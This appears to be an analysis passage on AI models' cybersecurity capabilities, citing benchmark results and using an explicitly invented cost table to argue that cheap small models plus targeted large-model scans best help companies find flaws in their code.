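Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none in the most difficult category.

Nothing suggests that MAI-Cyber-1-Flash could do anything similar. It solved no ExploitGym tasks, and breaking into a network requires many more steps than exploiting one known flaw. But Microsoft built it to scan source code, and the successor's score on CyberGym-E2E suggests that a small model can compete much better there.

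A small model's main advantage is how much code it can cover. Suppose a company has 1,000 programs, each with one serious flaw, and $10,000 to spend. A large model costs $50 per program and finds 90% of the flaws, while a small one costs $1 and finds 60%:

| How the company spends the money | Programs scanned | Flaws found |
|---|---:|---:|
| Large model only | 200 | 180 |
| Small model only | 1,000 | 600 |
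| Small model on everything, then the large model on 180 programs | 1,000 | About 665 |

The figures are invented, and the last row assumes that the large model finds 90% of the flaws the small one missed. They show why a weaker model can protect a company better than a stronger one when money is limited. The small model alone would cost $1,000, and spending the rest of the budget on the large model would find about 65 more flaws.

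About 335 flaws would remain, and many would probably be ones that only a stronger model can find. An attacker with such a model doesn't have to scan all 1,000 programs, and at $50 a run could afford to scan the most promising ones repeatedly. The company should therefore use the large model first on programs that anyone on the internet can reach or that hold sensitive data.

MDASH's combination of a small model and a large one suits this strategy, but OpenAI has released several stronger general models since GPT-5.4, the large model MDASH uses. Engineers can easily switch MDASH to one of these, so the main obstacles are likely to be price and OpenAI's permission.
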